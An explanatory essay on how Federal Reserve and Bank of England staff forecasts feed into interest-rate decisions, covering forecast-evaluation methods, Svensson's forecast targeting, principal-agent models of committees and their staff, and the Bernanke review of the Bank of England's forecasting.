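# Central bank staff forecasts and how far policymakers should depend on them

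## How staff forecasts reach the people who set interest rates

Central banks raise and lower short-term interest rates to control inflation and, in the United States, also to support employment. A change in rates can take a year or more to affect prices, so the people who set rates have to act on a forecast. At most large central banks, a committee sets rates and staff economists supply the forecast. In the United States, the committee is the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), part of the Federal Reserve, and the forecasters are the economists of the Federal Reserve Board in Washington, known as the Board staff.

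Under this arrangement, policymakers have the authority to set rates, but their staff have much of the knowledge. In *The FOMC versus the Staff* (2008), the economists Christina and David Romer describe the staff forecast as the work of "hundreds of highly trained professionals", and for decades it was more accurate on inflation than the forecasts that private firms sold. Policymakers could take the forecast as given and only choose a policy, form their own forecasts, or bring in other advisers to argue with the staff. Romer and Romer point out that first principles cannot settle which approach is best. The answer depends on how well each side forecasts, and it may differ between countries and decades.

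### The committee and its staff

The FOMC's main decision is the target range for the federal funds rate, the rate banks charge each other for overnight loans. Mortgage rates, company borrowing costs and the exchange rate tend to respond to it. On October 28, 2026, the committee kept the range at 3¾ to 4 percent by a vote of 10 to 2, according to Morningstar's *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement* (2026).

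The seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board and the presidents of the twelve regional Reserve Banks take part in the discussion. The US president nominates the governors and the Senate confirms them, while the directors of each Reserve Bank choose its president with the Board's approval. Only twelve of the nineteen policymakers vote at any one time: the governors, the president of the New York bank, and four other presidents who rotate each year. Writers on the Federal Reserve still often call all nineteen "members". Many are economists by training, and Romer and Romer note that economists and professional forecasters have held more of the seats over time. The gap in knowledge between committee and staff is therefore narrower than the one between, say, a government minister and a ministry's engineers.

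The Board staff are permanent employees with no vote. They work in divisions that cover the domestic economy, international finance, monetary policy and financial stability. Each Reserve Bank also employs its own economists, who give its president a second source of advice. "Staff forecast", however, means the one the Board staff prepare for the whole committee.

### One meeting, from forecast to publication

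The FOMC meets eight times a year. In 2027 one of those meetings will be about long-run strategy, with no vote on rates, and the chairman expects two such meetings in 2028, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026). About two weeks before a meeting, the Reserve Banks publish the Beige Book, a digest of what businesses and other contacts in each region have told them. Meanwhile the Board staff work on their forecast of growth, unemployment and inflation over the coming quarters.

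That forecast is judgmental, meaning that the economists consult statistical models but settle on the final numbers themselves and can depart from a model when they think it has missed something. This judgment affects the forecasts. *Fed's forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises*, by Chudik and Martínez García of the Dallas Reserve Bank, compares the staff's inflation forecasts with Blue Chip, a monthly survey of private forecasters. The private consensus moved smoothly and stayed close to recent inflation, while the staff were more willing to forecast a break from it, sometimes wrongly, as in the deflation scare of the early 2000s.

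From 1964 to 2010 the staff sent policymakers their forecast in a green-covered document called the Greenbook, about six days before the meeting. A companion volume, the Bluebook, usually followed a day later and set out the policy options. In June 2010 the staff merged the two into the Tealbook. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcripts and other historical materials*, Tealbook A contains the analysis and forecast, and Tealbook B contains the alternatives the committee could consider. The same staff therefore prepare both the forecast and the policy options, and the members have read both before their discussion begins.

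The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) describe how this worked at the meeting of July 28–29, 2026. The manager of the Federal Reserve's market operations first reported on financial markets, where investors saw about a one-in-three chance of a rate increase at that meeting. The staff then reviewed the data. Consumer prices had risen 4.1 percent in the year to May, against a target of 2 percent, and the staff estimated a rise of 3.7 percent for the year to June. After that, the staff presented their outlook. They expected inflation to decline over the rest of the year, fall again in 2027 and reach about 2 percent in 2028, much as they had forecast in June. They thought inflation was more likely to be above this path than below it.

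After the staff spoke, the policymakers gave their own views of the economy in what is known as the "go-around". Most of them also expected inflation to fall over the rest of the year, though many said it might be more persistent. They then turned to policy, and nine members voted to leave the range at 3½ to 3¾ percent. Three Reserve Bank presidents, Beth Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan, wanted to raise it by a quarter of a point. The committee raised rates in September.

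All twelve voters had the same staff forecast, so their disagreement must have had another source. The participants who favoured an increase said that price pressures looked broad based and that the committee needed a tighter policy to meet its goals. Their case combined a prediction that inflation would not fall fast enough by itself with a judgment about how much risk of high inflation the committee should accept. The two are hard to separate in an actual argument, which is one reason it is difficult to leave the predictions to the staff and the judgments to the committee. Romer and Romer observe that FOMC members spend much of their policy discussion on what an action would do, and less on which outcome would be better.

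Policymakers also submit their own projections at four meetings a year. Since October 2007 these have covered all nineteen participants, and the Federal Reserve now publishes them, without names, as the Summary of Economic Projections. From 1979 until then, the committee reported its forecasts to Congress twice a year. The practice may not last, since Kevin Warsh, who became chairman in May 2026, submitted no interest-rate path the following month, leaving 18 of a possible 19 submissions, according to Saphir's *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review* (2026). Warsh also set up five task forces, including one on communication and one on the data the Federal Reserve relies on, according to The Straits Times' *Warsh kicks off new Fed era with sweeping review as rates remain unchanged* (2026).

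The public learns of this in stages. The committee announces its decision the same day in a short statement. July's statement had three paragraphs and no forecast. The minutes follow three weeks later and describe the staff's outlook in prose, with few figures. The Tealbook and the meeting transcript come out only after about five years.

### Why evidence on recent years is scarce

Researchers can't evaluate the staff's forecasts until they are made public. The Philadelphia Fed's *Tealbook (formerly Greenbook) Data Sets*, the collection most researchers use, includes the staff's projections after a lag of five years. The wait is often longer, because the Federal Reserve has tended to release a whole year's documents together at the end of the fifth year after it. On that schedule, the forecasts from 2021 and 2022, when American inflation reached its highest level in four decades, come out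 at the end of 2026 and 2027 respectively. Chudik and Martínez García published a comparison in 2026 using the longest run of public forecasts they could, which ended in December 2019.

Any claim that staff forecasts are more accurate than someone else's is therefore about forecasts made some years ago. The economists, their models and the behaviour of inflation may all have changed since.

There is also less evidence than one would expect from the number of documents. The Dallas comparison covers 318 staff forecasts over almost forty years, but each one extends four quarters ahead, and the staff produce a new one every six weeks or so. A single jump in the oil price can therefore make half a dozen in a row wrong, and a researcher who counts these as six separate failures will be far too confident in the result. There are even fewer forecasts by the committee members themselves, who made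 them only twice a year for most of the period that economists have studied.

The delay is useful for comparing the staff's forecasts with private ones. In *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (1996), Romer and Romer point out that because outsiders cannot see the staff's forecast when it is made, it can contain information they lack. If the Federal Reserve published it at once, private firms could copy it, and comparing the two would reveal little about who had known more.

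### What a forecast assumes about policy

Interest rates affect inflation, so any inflation forecast requires an assumption about them. The staff choose a path for the federal funds rate, called a conditioning assumption, and base the rest of the forecast on it. The Philadelphia Fed collection includes the staff's assumptions about the federal funds rate, other interest rates, the exchange rate and share prices.

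The first of these is awkward, since it is a guess about what the readers of the forecast will decide. Suppose the staff assume that the committee will raise rates by one percentage point over the coming year, and on that basis forecast inflation of 2.5 percent. Suppose also that each point on the interest rate takes 0.3 points off inflation within the period. The committee then leaves rates alone and inflation comes out at 2.8 percent. The staff have missed by 0.3 points even though they understood the economy perfectly. In general:

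forecast error = m × (actual rate path − assumed rate path) + everything else the staff got wrong

Here m is the effect on inflation of a one-percentage-point rise in the interest rate, −0.3 in the example. The first term measures the staff's error in predicting the committee's rate decisions, and the second measures their error in predicting the economy. A large first term can mean that the forecast was useful. If the staff forecast 4 percent inflation at unchanged rates, and the committee responds by raising rates and gets 3.5 percent, the forecast missed because the committee acted on it.

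The assumed path of interest rates matters for interpreting a forecast as well as for grading it. In July 2026 the staff expected inflation of about 2 percent in 2028. That forecast suggests the existing interest rate was high enough if the staff assumed it would stay unchanged, but it supports raising rates if they assumed a series of increases. The published minutes give the forecast but not the assumed rate path.

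This problem also affects comparisons between staff and committee forecasts. Romer and Romer note that committee members have more freedom than the staff in what they assume about future policy. Members also know how they intend to vote. A member's inflation forecast could therefore be more accurate than the staff's only because the member knew more about the committee's plans. The difficulty is different at the Bank of England, where the rate-setting committee has traditionally published the forecast as its own.

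### Two ways to compare forecasts

The simplest measure of forecast accuracy is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between outcomes and forecasts. Lower is better. Squaring stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling out, and it makes one large miss count for more than several small ones with the same total. For example, two errors of 1 point give an average of 1, while one error of 2 points and one of zero give an average of 2. The square root converts the figure back into percentage points. In the Dallas comparison, both the staff and the private forecasters had a mean squared error of about 1.6, which corresponds to a typical miss of roughly 1.3 points.

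Mean squared error tells a committee who has been closer on average. A committee that already has the staff's forecast on the table needs to know something different, which is whether a second forecast would improve on it. For that, economists use a combination regression. They collect many past forecasts and outcomes and find the numbers a, b and c that make this equation fit best:

outcome = a + b × (staff forecast) + c × (other forecast)

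The constant a corrects for any steady tendency to forecast too high or too low. The weights b and c show how far to rely on each forecast when both are known. If c is zero, the other forecast adds nothing and the committee can ignore it. If c is clearly above zero, the other forecaster knew something the staff did not, because for any given staff forecast, the outcome tended to be higher when the other forecast was higher.

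The two measures can disagree. In an invented example, a country's inflation is normally 2 percent and changes only with consumer demand and the price of oil. The staff judge demand perfectly but ignore oil, and an oil trader does the reverse.

| Year | Inflation | Staff forecast | Trader's forecast | Staff error | Trader's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
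| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

The trader's forecasts are less accurate than the staff's, with a mean squared error of 1.0 against 0.25, but they contain the one piece of information the staff lack. The regression therefore gives both forecasts a weight of 1, with a constant of −2 because each forecast already includes the normal 2 percent. Adding the two forecasts and subtracting 2 gives exactly the right result every year. A committee that chose between the forecasts by mean squared error would use only the staff's and miss the trader's information.

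Romer and Romer used a similar method in 1996. They tested whether the gap between the Federal Reserve's forecast and the private one predicted the private forecasters' errors. This is equivalent to a combination regression whose two weights must add up to 1. In the invented country, it gives the staff a weight of 0.8 and the trader 0.2, and the mean squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.20. A plain average would have raised it to 0.31, so a committee can also do harm by giving a second opinion too much weight. With real forecasts, a plain average sometimes works well. Chudik and Martínez García found a mean squared error of 1.63 for the staff, 1.58 for the private consensus and 1.54 for the average of the two.

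In the opposite case, a committee member copies the staff's forecast and adds a small random number to it. The member's mean squared error will be almost as low as the staff's, but the member's forecast deserves no weight.

FOMC members see the staff's forecast before they make their own, so they face a harder test than outsiders do. If a member used the staff's forecast fully and added accurate information, the resulting forecast would already contain everything useful in the staff's. In the regression, a and b would then be zero and c would be 1. If b is large instead, the members have failed to use information they had. But when members stay very close to the staff's forecast, the two forecasts rise and fall together, and no regression can precisely estimate how much each contributes.

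## The view that staff should forecast and the committee should choose

A committee with a good staff forecast can simply accept it. The staff estimate what would happen to inflation and employment under several paths for interest rates, and the committee picks the outcome it prefers. Members argue about which outcome is better but rely on the staff to estimate what a rate increase would do.

The best-known version of this view comes from the Swedish economist Lars Svensson (1998), in *Inflation Targeting as a Monetary Policy Rule*. He was writing about central banks that had recently adopted a numerical inflation target, such as those of New Zealand, Canada and the United Kingdom. Such a bank has only loose control over inflation, because interest rates take a year or two to work and other events affect inflation in the meantime. It has much more control over its own inflation forecast,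 which it can change at once by changing the planned path of rates. Svensson therefore proposed that the bank set policy to bring its forecast into line with the target, which he called inflation-forecast targeting.

In his scheme, the staff forecast inflation and the output gap, which is the difference between what the economy produces and what it can sustainably produce, for each of several possible interest-rate paths. The committee then chooses the pair of forecasts that "look best", meaning that inflation returns to its target and the output gap to zero at an appropriate speed. It sets today's rate at the first step of the matching interest-rate path. Svensson (2005), in *Monetary Policy with Judgment*, adds that policymakers need no formula for setting rates, since they can study the graphs and choose. Woodford, in *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy*, lists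 the Bank of England, Sweden's Riksbank, Norges Bank and the Reserve Bank of New Zealand as the clearest examples of banks that work in roughly this way.

The staff can still use their judgment. Svensson and Tetlow (2005), in *Optimal Policy Projections*, showed how to keep that judgment in the forecast while varying the policy. They worked out what adjustments would make the Federal Reserve Board's main economic model reproduce a Greenbook forecast, and held those adjustments fixed. They then used the model to calculate the path of interest rates that best met a stated set of aims. A committee could use this method to see what policy the staff's view of the economy implied for people who cared more, or less, about unemployment.

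Svensson also thought the forecast would make the discussion more disciplined. A member who hears alarming news from an exporter has to show that it changes the inflation forecast at the horizon policy can affect. Otherwise, it is no reason to change rates. And if the bank publishes its forecasts, outsiders can compare them with other people's and judge the policy almost immediately, without waiting two years to see what happens to inflation. The Federal Reserve gives up most of this outside scrutiny by keeping the staff forecast private for five years.

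### Why the two jobs can be separated

Economists usually write a committee's aims as a loss function, a formula that gives each outcome a score, with lower scores better. Svensson's uses inflation and the output gap. A version with unemployment is easier to follow:

loss = (inflation − 2)² + λ × (unemployment − 4)²

The committee wants inflation of 2 percent and unemployment of 4 percent. Squaring the misses from these targets penalises large ones most, as in mean squared error. λ (lambda) is the weight on unemployment relative to inflation. In an invented example, the staff present two options to two committee members, one who uses a λ of 0.5 and one who uses a λ of 2.

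| Option | Inflation forecast | Unemployment forecast | Loss if λ = 0.5 | Loss if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold rates | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Raise rates | 2.4 | 4.8 | 0.48 | 1.44 |

The two members agree on every number in the forecast, but the member with a λ of 0.5 votes to raise rates and the member with a λ of 2 votes to hold them. The vote changes at a λ of about 1.3. More economic analysis would not settle their disagreement, because it is about how much unemployment is worth accepting to reduce inflation.

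The forecasts in the table are single numbers, and real outcomes are uncertain. Suppose inflation is equally likely to come out one point above or one point below the forecast, whatever the committee does. If it holds rates, inflation will be 4 or 2, and the inflation part of the loss will be 4 or 0, an average of 2. If it raises them, inflation will be 3.4 or 1.4, and the average is 1.16. Uncertainty has added exactly 1 to each option, so neither member has a reason to change their vote. The general formula is:

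average of (inflation − 2)² = (mean forecast − 2)² + variance

The variance measures how widely outcomes spread around the forecast. If the economy behaves linearly (twice the rate increase has twice the effect) and shocks simply add to the result, the variance is the same for every option, so the best decision depends only on the mean forecasts. This result, known as certainty equivalence, is the formal basis for the division of labour. The staff can supply one number per variable for each option without knowing anyone's λ, and the committee can choose without knowing how the staff got the numbers.

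The result also depends on squaring the misses. *The Inflation Forecast and the Loss Function* (Svensson, 2003) discusses a rival formula, favoured by Charles Goodhart, a former member of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, in which the loss is the size of the miss. A committee with that loss function needs the median forecast, the figure that inflation is equally likely to be above or below. If there is an 80 percent chance of 2.5 percent inflation and a 20 percent chance of 5 percent, the mean is 3 and the median is 2.5. The staff therefore need to know something about the committee's values to decide which number to report. Svensson prefers squares because, under Goodhart's formula, reducing inflation by 0.1 points is worth as much when inflation is 0.1 points above the target as when it is 2 points above.

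### Who should weigh the aims

Romer and Romer end their 2008 paper by recommending much the same arrangement for the FOMC. The staff would present policy options with their forecast outcomes, and the members would take those forecasts as given and choose among the options. Their reason was mainly practical, since they had found that members' forecasts of inflation and unemployment added almost nothing to the staff's. They add that policymakers in many other countries are less likely to be experts, and so even less likely to have something to add, but they recommend that those countries test this. They are right to, because a small central bank may have a weaker staff as well as a less expert committee, and the Romers' own argument depends on the relative skill of the two.

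The Romers' second argument is about legitimacy. In *Christina and David Romer* (2008), an interview in the Minneapolis Reserve Bank's magazine, The Region, Christina Romer gave the example of a supply shock, such as a jump in the price of oil, which raises inflation and lowers output. The committee can limit one problem only by making the other worse, and no economic theory can identify the right balance. She thought people "appointed and confirmed through the democratic process" should make that choice. David Romer said the committee should never delegate it to the staff.

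This is a good argument against letting the staff set interest rates, but a weaker one against members making forecasts, since someone with a right to weigh the aims might also be good at economics. It also applies less well to the Reserve Bank presidents, who cast five of the FOMC's twelve votes, than to the governors, because elected politicians choose the governors but not the presidents.

If the committee's job is to weigh the aims, it could do so openly by announcing its loss function, as Svensson proposed for the MPC. Each member would work out their own λ by ranking a few possible outcomes, and the median would become the committee's. In the example above, a committee with a median λ over 1.3 would hold rates. Goodhart objected that members would find it hard to agree on a formula, and that a committee which wrote its own formula might seem to be choosing its own goals, a "democratic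 deficit". Svensson replied that the British finance minister had already instructed the MPC to avoid "undesirable volatility in output" when bringing inflation back to target. The committee would only be putting a number on that instruction, and the minister could object if the number was wrong.

### What the menu and the model have to get right

Svensson would also have the committee vote on how much the economy can produce without pushing up inflation. That is a question of fact, and the answer can matter more than λ. In the example, the 4 in the formula stands for the lowest unemployment rate the economy can sustain. Suppose the member with a λ of 2 comes to believe that this rate is 4.8 percent. The loss from holding interest rates rises from 1.00 to 2.28, and the loss from raising them falls from 1.44 to 0.16. The member now votes to raise rates, although neither the member's values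 nor the staff forecast has changed. Christina Romer told The Region that American policymakers in the 1960s and 1970s at one stage thought unemployment of perhaps 3 percent was sustainable, and she and David Romer blame poor policy in those years largely on mistaken beliefs of this kind.

Svensson's own career shows how hard it is to keep to the division. He later sat on the Riksbank's executive board, and a blog post called *Lars Svensson, Market Keynesian* quotes minutes in which he opposed the interest-rate path in the bank's main forecast. He said that the bank's forecast of foreign interest rates was too high and that it overestimated how fully the Swedish economy was using its resources. He added that even if both judgments were accepted, a lower path for rates would keep inflation closer to 2 percent and unemployment closer to its sustainable level. That last argument takes the forecast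 as given, but his first two objections were to the forecast itself, and a committee member can hardly set such objections aside when voting.

Even a correct mean forecast may be insufficient if the staff are unsure how strongly interest rates affect the economy. Suppose that in the example a rate increase is equally likely to have no effect or twice the expected effect. The staff's table does not change, and the mean forecasts are still 2.4 and 4.8. But for the member with a λ of 0.5, the loss from raising rates now averages 1.16 (either 1.00 or 1.32), while the loss from holding them is 1.00, so the member switches from raising to holding. The economist William Brainard analysed this problem in 1967. As Svensson explains, certainty equivalence fails in this case because the size of the committee's action affects the variance of the outcomes. Often the best response is a smaller move, though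 some patterns of uncertainty, or a wish to guard against the worst case, can justify a larger one. The staff would therefore need to report how sure they are about the effects of policy as well as their best guess, and the committee would need to understand what they report.

The staff also decide which options the committee sees. If the effects are linear, half the rate increase would give inflation of 2.7 percent and unemployment of 4.4 percent. The member with a λ of 2 scores this at 0.81, which is better than either holding rates or raising them in full. If the staff leave it out, that member votes to hold rates without knowing there was a better option. Members of the FOMC can propose something that isn't in the Tealbook, but only the staff can quickly produce a full forecast for it. Svensson avoids this problem by having the staff show the committee every feasible combination, but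 in practice they can present only a handful.

### When the staff have aims of their own

So far, staff have been assumed to have no preferences about policy. Economists have studied what happens when expert advisers do have preferences, mostly with companies in mind.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish the right to make a decision, which they call formal authority, from effective control over it, which they call real authority. A boss who knows much less than a subordinate will usually approve whatever the subordinate proposes, for fear of picking something worse. The subordinate then has real authority without any formal authority. In their model, the boss's expected benefit, before subtracting the cost of studying the question, is:

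benefit = B × [E + (1 − E) × e × α]

B is the benefit of the boss's ideal choice, E is the chance that the boss learns enough to find it, and e is the chance that the subordinate does. Alpha (α) is the share of B that the boss gets, on average, from the subordinate's favourite option, so it measures how well their aims match. If e and α are both 0.9, a boss who learns nothing still gets 81 percent of B, and independent study can add at most the other 19 percent. If α falls to 0.4, the boss gets only 36 percent by deferring and has much more to gain from studying the question. A committee can therefore sensibly defer to staff who are well informed and want roughly what it wants.

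The model also gives the boss a reason not to check too much. The subordinate's reward for investigating is proportional to 1 − E, because the work is wasted whenever the boss knows the answer and decides alone. If E rises from 0.1 to 0.5, that reward falls by almost half, and the subordinate puts in less effort. Aghion and Tirole add that subordinates gain real authority when their superiors are overloaded, short of time or numerous. All three conditions apply to the FOMC, whose nineteen policymakers get the staff's forecast about a week before they meet.

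A difference in aims can also affect what the staff report. Suppose that, given the committee's aims, the right rate increase is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 percentage point. The staff know the figure, but they would always like rates to be 0.1 points higher than the committee would. If the committee believes them, they will report 0.1 too much. If it subtracts 0.1, they will add 0.2, and soon the committee can't trust any exact figure. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that the informed side can then credibly report only a range, and that it can convey more when the two sides' preferences are closer. Here the staff can credibly say only whether the right increase is above or below 0.3. The committee responds with 0.65 or 0.15, the middle of each range, and its mean squared error is about 0.031.

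The committee would do better to let the staff decide. Rates would always be 0.1 points too high, but the mean squared error would be only 0.01. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found more generally that handing the decision to a better-informed agent beats asking for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large compared with the uncertainty. A committee that bound itself to believe the staff would get the same result, since the staff would report a figure 0.1 points too high and get the rate they wanted. Deferring to the staff can therefore be worthwhile even when they are known to be biased. In this example it is worthwhile until the bias reaches about 0.29 points, which is also the standard deviation of the committee's own uncertainty. Beyond that, the committee would do better to ignore the staff and raise rates by half a point every time.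 But members can't bind themselves in this way, because they keep their votes and will try to correct for any bias they suspect.

*Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which workers almost always told their manager the truth when their interests matched and distorted it when they didn't. The manager had to choose among three projects, and only the worker knew the circumstances that determined the payoffs. Usually the same project was best for both. Occasionally their interests conflicted, with one project paying the manager 120 and the worker 10, and another paying the reverse. If central bank staff behaved the same way, a committee would get honest forecasts at most meetings, but it could not rely on that record at a meeting where the staff wanted something different.

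There is some evidence that the Federal Reserve's own forecasts have been slanted. In *Bias in Federal Reserve inflation forecasts*, Capistrán (2008) found that they were systematically too low from late 1968 until Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979, and then too high until 1998. He concluded that, if the forecasts were rational, the forecasters treated inflation below target as worse than inflation above it before 1979, and did the reverse afterwards. On that reading, the forecasts already contained a judgment that Svensson and the Romers would leave to the committee. But the forecasters may simply have been slow to notice that inflation rose in the 1970s and fell afterwards, which would have produced the same errors. Either way, a committee that had learned in the 1970s to correct the staff's inflation forecast by adding the average past error would have made it worse in the 1980s.

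## The view that members must form their own forecasts

A committee member who accepts the staff's forecast also accepts the judgments in it. A rival view is that members should use the staff's work but decide for themselves where the economy is heading. Donald Kohn worked on the Board staff before he became the Federal Reserve's vice chairman. In *Expertise and Macroeconomic Policy*, Kohn (2008) described rate decisions as "judgment calls", which forecasts and discussion can inform.

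Kohn wanted several members who fully understood the models behind the discussion. But he also valued bankers, who know how a rate change reaches borrowers, and business people, who know how to interpret reports from firms. He thought one of the hardest parts of the job was recognising when the economy had stopped behaving as the models predicted, and that experts in monetary policy were not necessarily better at this. If he was right, a good average record isn't enough to justify deferring to the staff, because their forecast may fail just when the committee most needs it.

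His evidence was weaker than his argument. He pointed to the good performance of the American economy since the late 1970s and of the British economy since the Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) began work, though he accepted that other things had contributed. He spoke in January 2008, after a severe recession had started in the United States.

### How a different forecast changes a vote

In the earlier two-option example, the member with a λ of 0.5 voted to raise rates. Suppose this member now expects inflation to be 0.5 points lower than the staff do, whichever option the committee chooses. Holding rates would give inflation of 2.5 percent and a loss of 0.25. Raising them would give inflation of 1.9 percent and, because of the higher unemployment, a loss of 0.33. The member now votes to hold, although their values have not changed.

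The member needs to be very confident to justify holding rates, though. Holding produces a loss 0.52 higher than raising would if the staff are right, while raising produces a loss only 0.08 higher than holding would if the member is right. Holding is therefore the better choice only if the member's forecast has at least an 87 percent chance of being the correct one of the two. A member who gives the staff one chance in six of being right should still vote to raise. Members can form their own forecasts and still give most of the weight to someone else's.

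Kohn suspected that disagreements of this kind explain many real votes. He was commenting on a study by Timothy Besley, Neil Meads and Paolo Surico, who found that MPC members voted differently from one another but that their backgrounds did not explain the differences. Besley, Meads and Surico assumed that all members had the same forecast, so they attributed every difference to how members responded to it. Kohn replied that some of the differences probably came from the members' own forecasts, and that even small differences between forecasts could have a large effect on votes if they lasted.

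Gorduza, Silva Paranhos and Yotzov (2026) provide some support for this in *Narratives under the microscope*. They used large language models to extract each member's views on inflation and growth from transcripts of MPC meetings between 2015 and 2017. Views on both helped to predict votes for higher rates, while only views on growth explained votes for a cut. The evidence is suggestive at best, since a member who has already decided to vote for an increase has a reason to talk about inflation.

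Another argument for independent judgment is that members must answer for their votes. Each MPC member has one vote and can be called before a parliamentary committee to defend it. When Megan Greene, an external member, sought reappointment in 2026, she told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that her written answers were "entirely my own" and that this was vital to her accountability. She also insisted in *Treasury Committee Re-appointment Questionnaire for Megan Greene* (Greene, 2026) that members must be free to explain their votes in their own words. But a member can give reasons for a vote without having a personal forecast. Government ministers regularly defend decisions that depend on their officials' estimates, and an MPC member could do the same by explaining why the staff's forecast deserved trust.

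But some forecasting judgments are hard to leave to technicians. The Bank of England's main economic model, COMPASS, assumes that people always expect inflation of 2 percent in the long run, so inflation in the model always returns to the target eventually. Whether people will still expect 2 percent after several years of much higher inflation depends on how far they trust the central bank, which is a matter of judgment. The Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review* suggests that relying too heavily on this assumption probably led the Bank to treat the inflation that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine as temporary.

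### A forecast that belonged to the committee

The Bank of England put this view into practice more fully than most central banks. Its Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) has nine members: the Governor, three deputy governors, the chief economist and four external members appointed by the Chancellor, Britain's finance minister. An Act of 1998 made the committee responsible for interest rates and required it to publish a quarterly report on its decisions, on inflation and on how it expected to meet its objectives. The Act did not require a forecast, but the committee included one. Because the report was the MPC's, the forecast was too, and the Bank called it the committee's "best collective judgement".

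In the early years, members had no staff forecast to accept or reject. Kohn, then on the Board staff, spent seven weeks at the Bank in 2000 reviewing how it worked. In his *Report to the Non-Executive Directors of the Court* (Kohn, 2000), he wrote that the Bank's models largely took the place of a staff forecast as the focus of discussion. The staff briefed members at length on new data but drew few conclusions about what it meant for inflation. Many members wanted more analysis, though they disagreed about how far the staff should go. Kohn also foresaw a problem with publishing the members' forecast, because it is much easier to state one person's view than the views of nine people who are each accountable for their own.

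By 2023 the staff were doing much more of the work. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting that year and reported in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024) that people often called the forecast "MPC-owned but staff-led". About five weeks before a decision, the staff settled their estimates for the current quarter and the next. A week or two later they showed members a provisional forecast for the following three years, and members questioned its assumptions and asked for changes. After several more joint meetings, members discussed a near-final draft about a week before the decision, then approved the numbers and the text.

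Members could change the forecast substantially. For example, they came to believe that high inflation was pushing up wages more strongly and for longer than the models implied, so they adjusted the forecasts for wages and inflation. The staff usually carried such adjustments forward into the next quarter's forecast and added any new ones.

Several past and present members told Bernanke that this work prepared them well for the policy discussion. Measures of forecast accuracy don't capture this benefit. When wage data come in unexpectedly high, a member who has argued over the wage assumption is more likely to know what to reconsider than one who has only read the final number.

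The Bank of England's MPC published a single central forecast, which did not show what any of its nine members believed individually. A member could vote against the interest-rate decision but not against the forecast. David Stockton, a former research director at the Federal Reserve, suggested in a 2012 review that the committee vote on the forecast as well, but the Bank did not adopt the idea. At the FOMC, by contrast, participants publish the range of their individual forecasts. Kohn thought that committee was too large and scattered to agree on a common one. In October 2007 its participants' forecasts of growth in 2008 differed by a full percentage point.

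The conditioning assumptions made the forecast even harder to interpret. The Bank took the future path of interest rates from financial markets, and tax and spending from the government's latest announcements, even when members expected something else. In November 2022 it forecast a long recession, largely because markets expected higher interest rates than the committee probably did. The Governor told reporters that the committee thought the right path for rates was closer to no change than to the market path. The recession did not happen. Central Banking's *What is forecasting for?* said that mixing the staff's projections with the committee's views could produce a forecast that "no-one believes in".

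Bernanke also heard several people ask whether the forecast was an input to the policy decision or a "joint product" with it, meaning that members shaped the forecast partly to justify the policy they had in mind. A committee that wants to raise rates can always find grounds for a slightly higher inflation forecast, but it can then no longer use that forecast to check whether raising rates is a mistake.

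### What Bernanke found

The Bank's governing body commissioned the review in May 2023, after British inflation reached 11.1 percent in 2022. Bernanke and his team conducted about 60 interviews, and he sat in on one policy decision. He praised the staff but found that some of their software was out of date and that they often had to move results from one model to another by hand. COMPASS was still officially the main model, but the staff no longer used it to estimate the effects of interest rates. They spent so much time producing each quarter's forecast that they had little left to repair the models, and the neglected models slowed the next forecast further.

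Bernanke attributes this to the demands of the quarterly round and does not single out the committee's role. Still, a forecast that nine people must discuss, amend and approve takes more staff time than one the staff can finish themselves. Bernanke also found too much incrementalism, meaning that staff and members started each forecast from the previous one and made small changes. Because old judgments remained in the numbers, they could be slow to see that the economy had changed or that a model no longer worked.

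The members' involvement brought no obvious gain in accuracy. Bernanke compared one-year-ahead inflation forecasts at six central banks whose policymakers have different roles in producing them. The typical miss in the table is the root mean squared error, in percentage points.

| Central bank | Policymakers' part in the forecast | Typical miss, 2015–19 | Typical miss, April 2021 to September 2023 |
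|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | Extensive | 0.64 | 4.60 |
| European Central Bank | Little or none | 0.67 | 4.99 |
| Sweden's Riksbank | Some, with formal approval | 0.38 | 5.01 |
| Bank of Canada | Some, with formal approval | 0.41 | 3.07 |
| Norges Bank | Some, with formal approval | 1.02 | 3.63 |
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | Some, with formal approval | 0.65 | 4.22 |

The Bank of England and the European Central Bank are at opposite ends of this range of arrangements, but their results were almost the same before the pandemic and close after it. The comparison is rough, because the jump in gas prices hit Britain and the euro area harder than some other places. British private forecasters, who faced the same shocks as the Bank, had a typical miss of 4.67 in the later period. Their errors over the whole period had a correlation of 0.97 with the Bank's, so they were mostly wrong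 at the same times and in the same direction. An earlier comparison was slightly less favourable to the MPC. The Bank of England's 2013 speech *Forecast errors* quotes Stockton's finding that the committee's recent forecasts had been "marginally worse" than those of outsiders.

Bernanke made 12 recommendations. He wanted the Bank to modernise its software, give its models more staff time, and replace or thoroughly rebuild COMPASS. He also said the staff should identify large forecast errors and meet members regularly to consider whether a model or a judgment had caused them. Each forecast should come with alternative scenarios, such as a different path for interest rates or a different assumption about how the economy works. In public, the committee should give less prominence to its central forecast and drop the fan charts, which show the range of possible outcomes around it. Members had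 been adjusting the width and tilt of these charts with little or no data to support the changes.

The scenarios would bring the MPC closer to the menu of options that Svensson had proposed, and Bernanke cites him on this point. Bernanke would also use scenarios to test the members' judgments. The staff would remove a judgment from the forecast and show how the forecast changed.

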